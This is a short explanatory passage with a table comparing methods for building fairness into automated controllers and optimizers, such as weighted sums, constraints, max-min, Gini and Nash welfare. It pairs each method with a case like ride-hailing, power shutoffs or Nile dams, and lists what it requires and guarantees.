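The table pairs each method with a case that used it or that it could suit. The Nile is a suggested case for Nash welfare, since the study there did not use it. "Retraining" applies only to learned controllers, because an optimizer just has to solve its problem again.

| Method | Case | What must be known | Can the weights or limits change without retraining? | What is guaranteed |
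|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Power shutoffs weighted by vulnerability | A weight for each place | Yes, with an optimizer | The best weighted total, but nothing for any one place |
| Fairness term added at matching | Simple Incentives in ride-hailing | Past service rates and learned values | Yes | Better service for the worst-served pair in one assignment, if a car is within reach |
| Inequality penalty in the reward | Learned solar curtailment | Each home's losses | Usually not | Nothing, and leveling down is possible |
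| Constraint in an optimizer | Ambulance rotation in Utrecht | A model of the system | Yes | The limit holds if the model is right |
| Constraint with a multiplier in RL | HCRide and power repairs | A measurable limit, and a simulator or records | Usually not | At best, the limit holds on average |
| Max-min | Burying power lines in Texas | Losses on a common scale | There are no weights to change | The highest possible minimum, if the optimizer finds the best plan |
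| Generalized Gini welfare | Traffic lights | Benefits on a common scale | Yes, if training covered many weights | The objective never favors leveling down |
| Nash welfare | Dams on the Nile | A zero point for each country | Only if the controller takes weights as an input | No fast method can always get close to the best expected welfare, unless P = NP |
| Set of policies | Dams on the Nile | A separate score for each objective | Yes, by choosing another policy | A choice of trade-offs, some of them very unequal |
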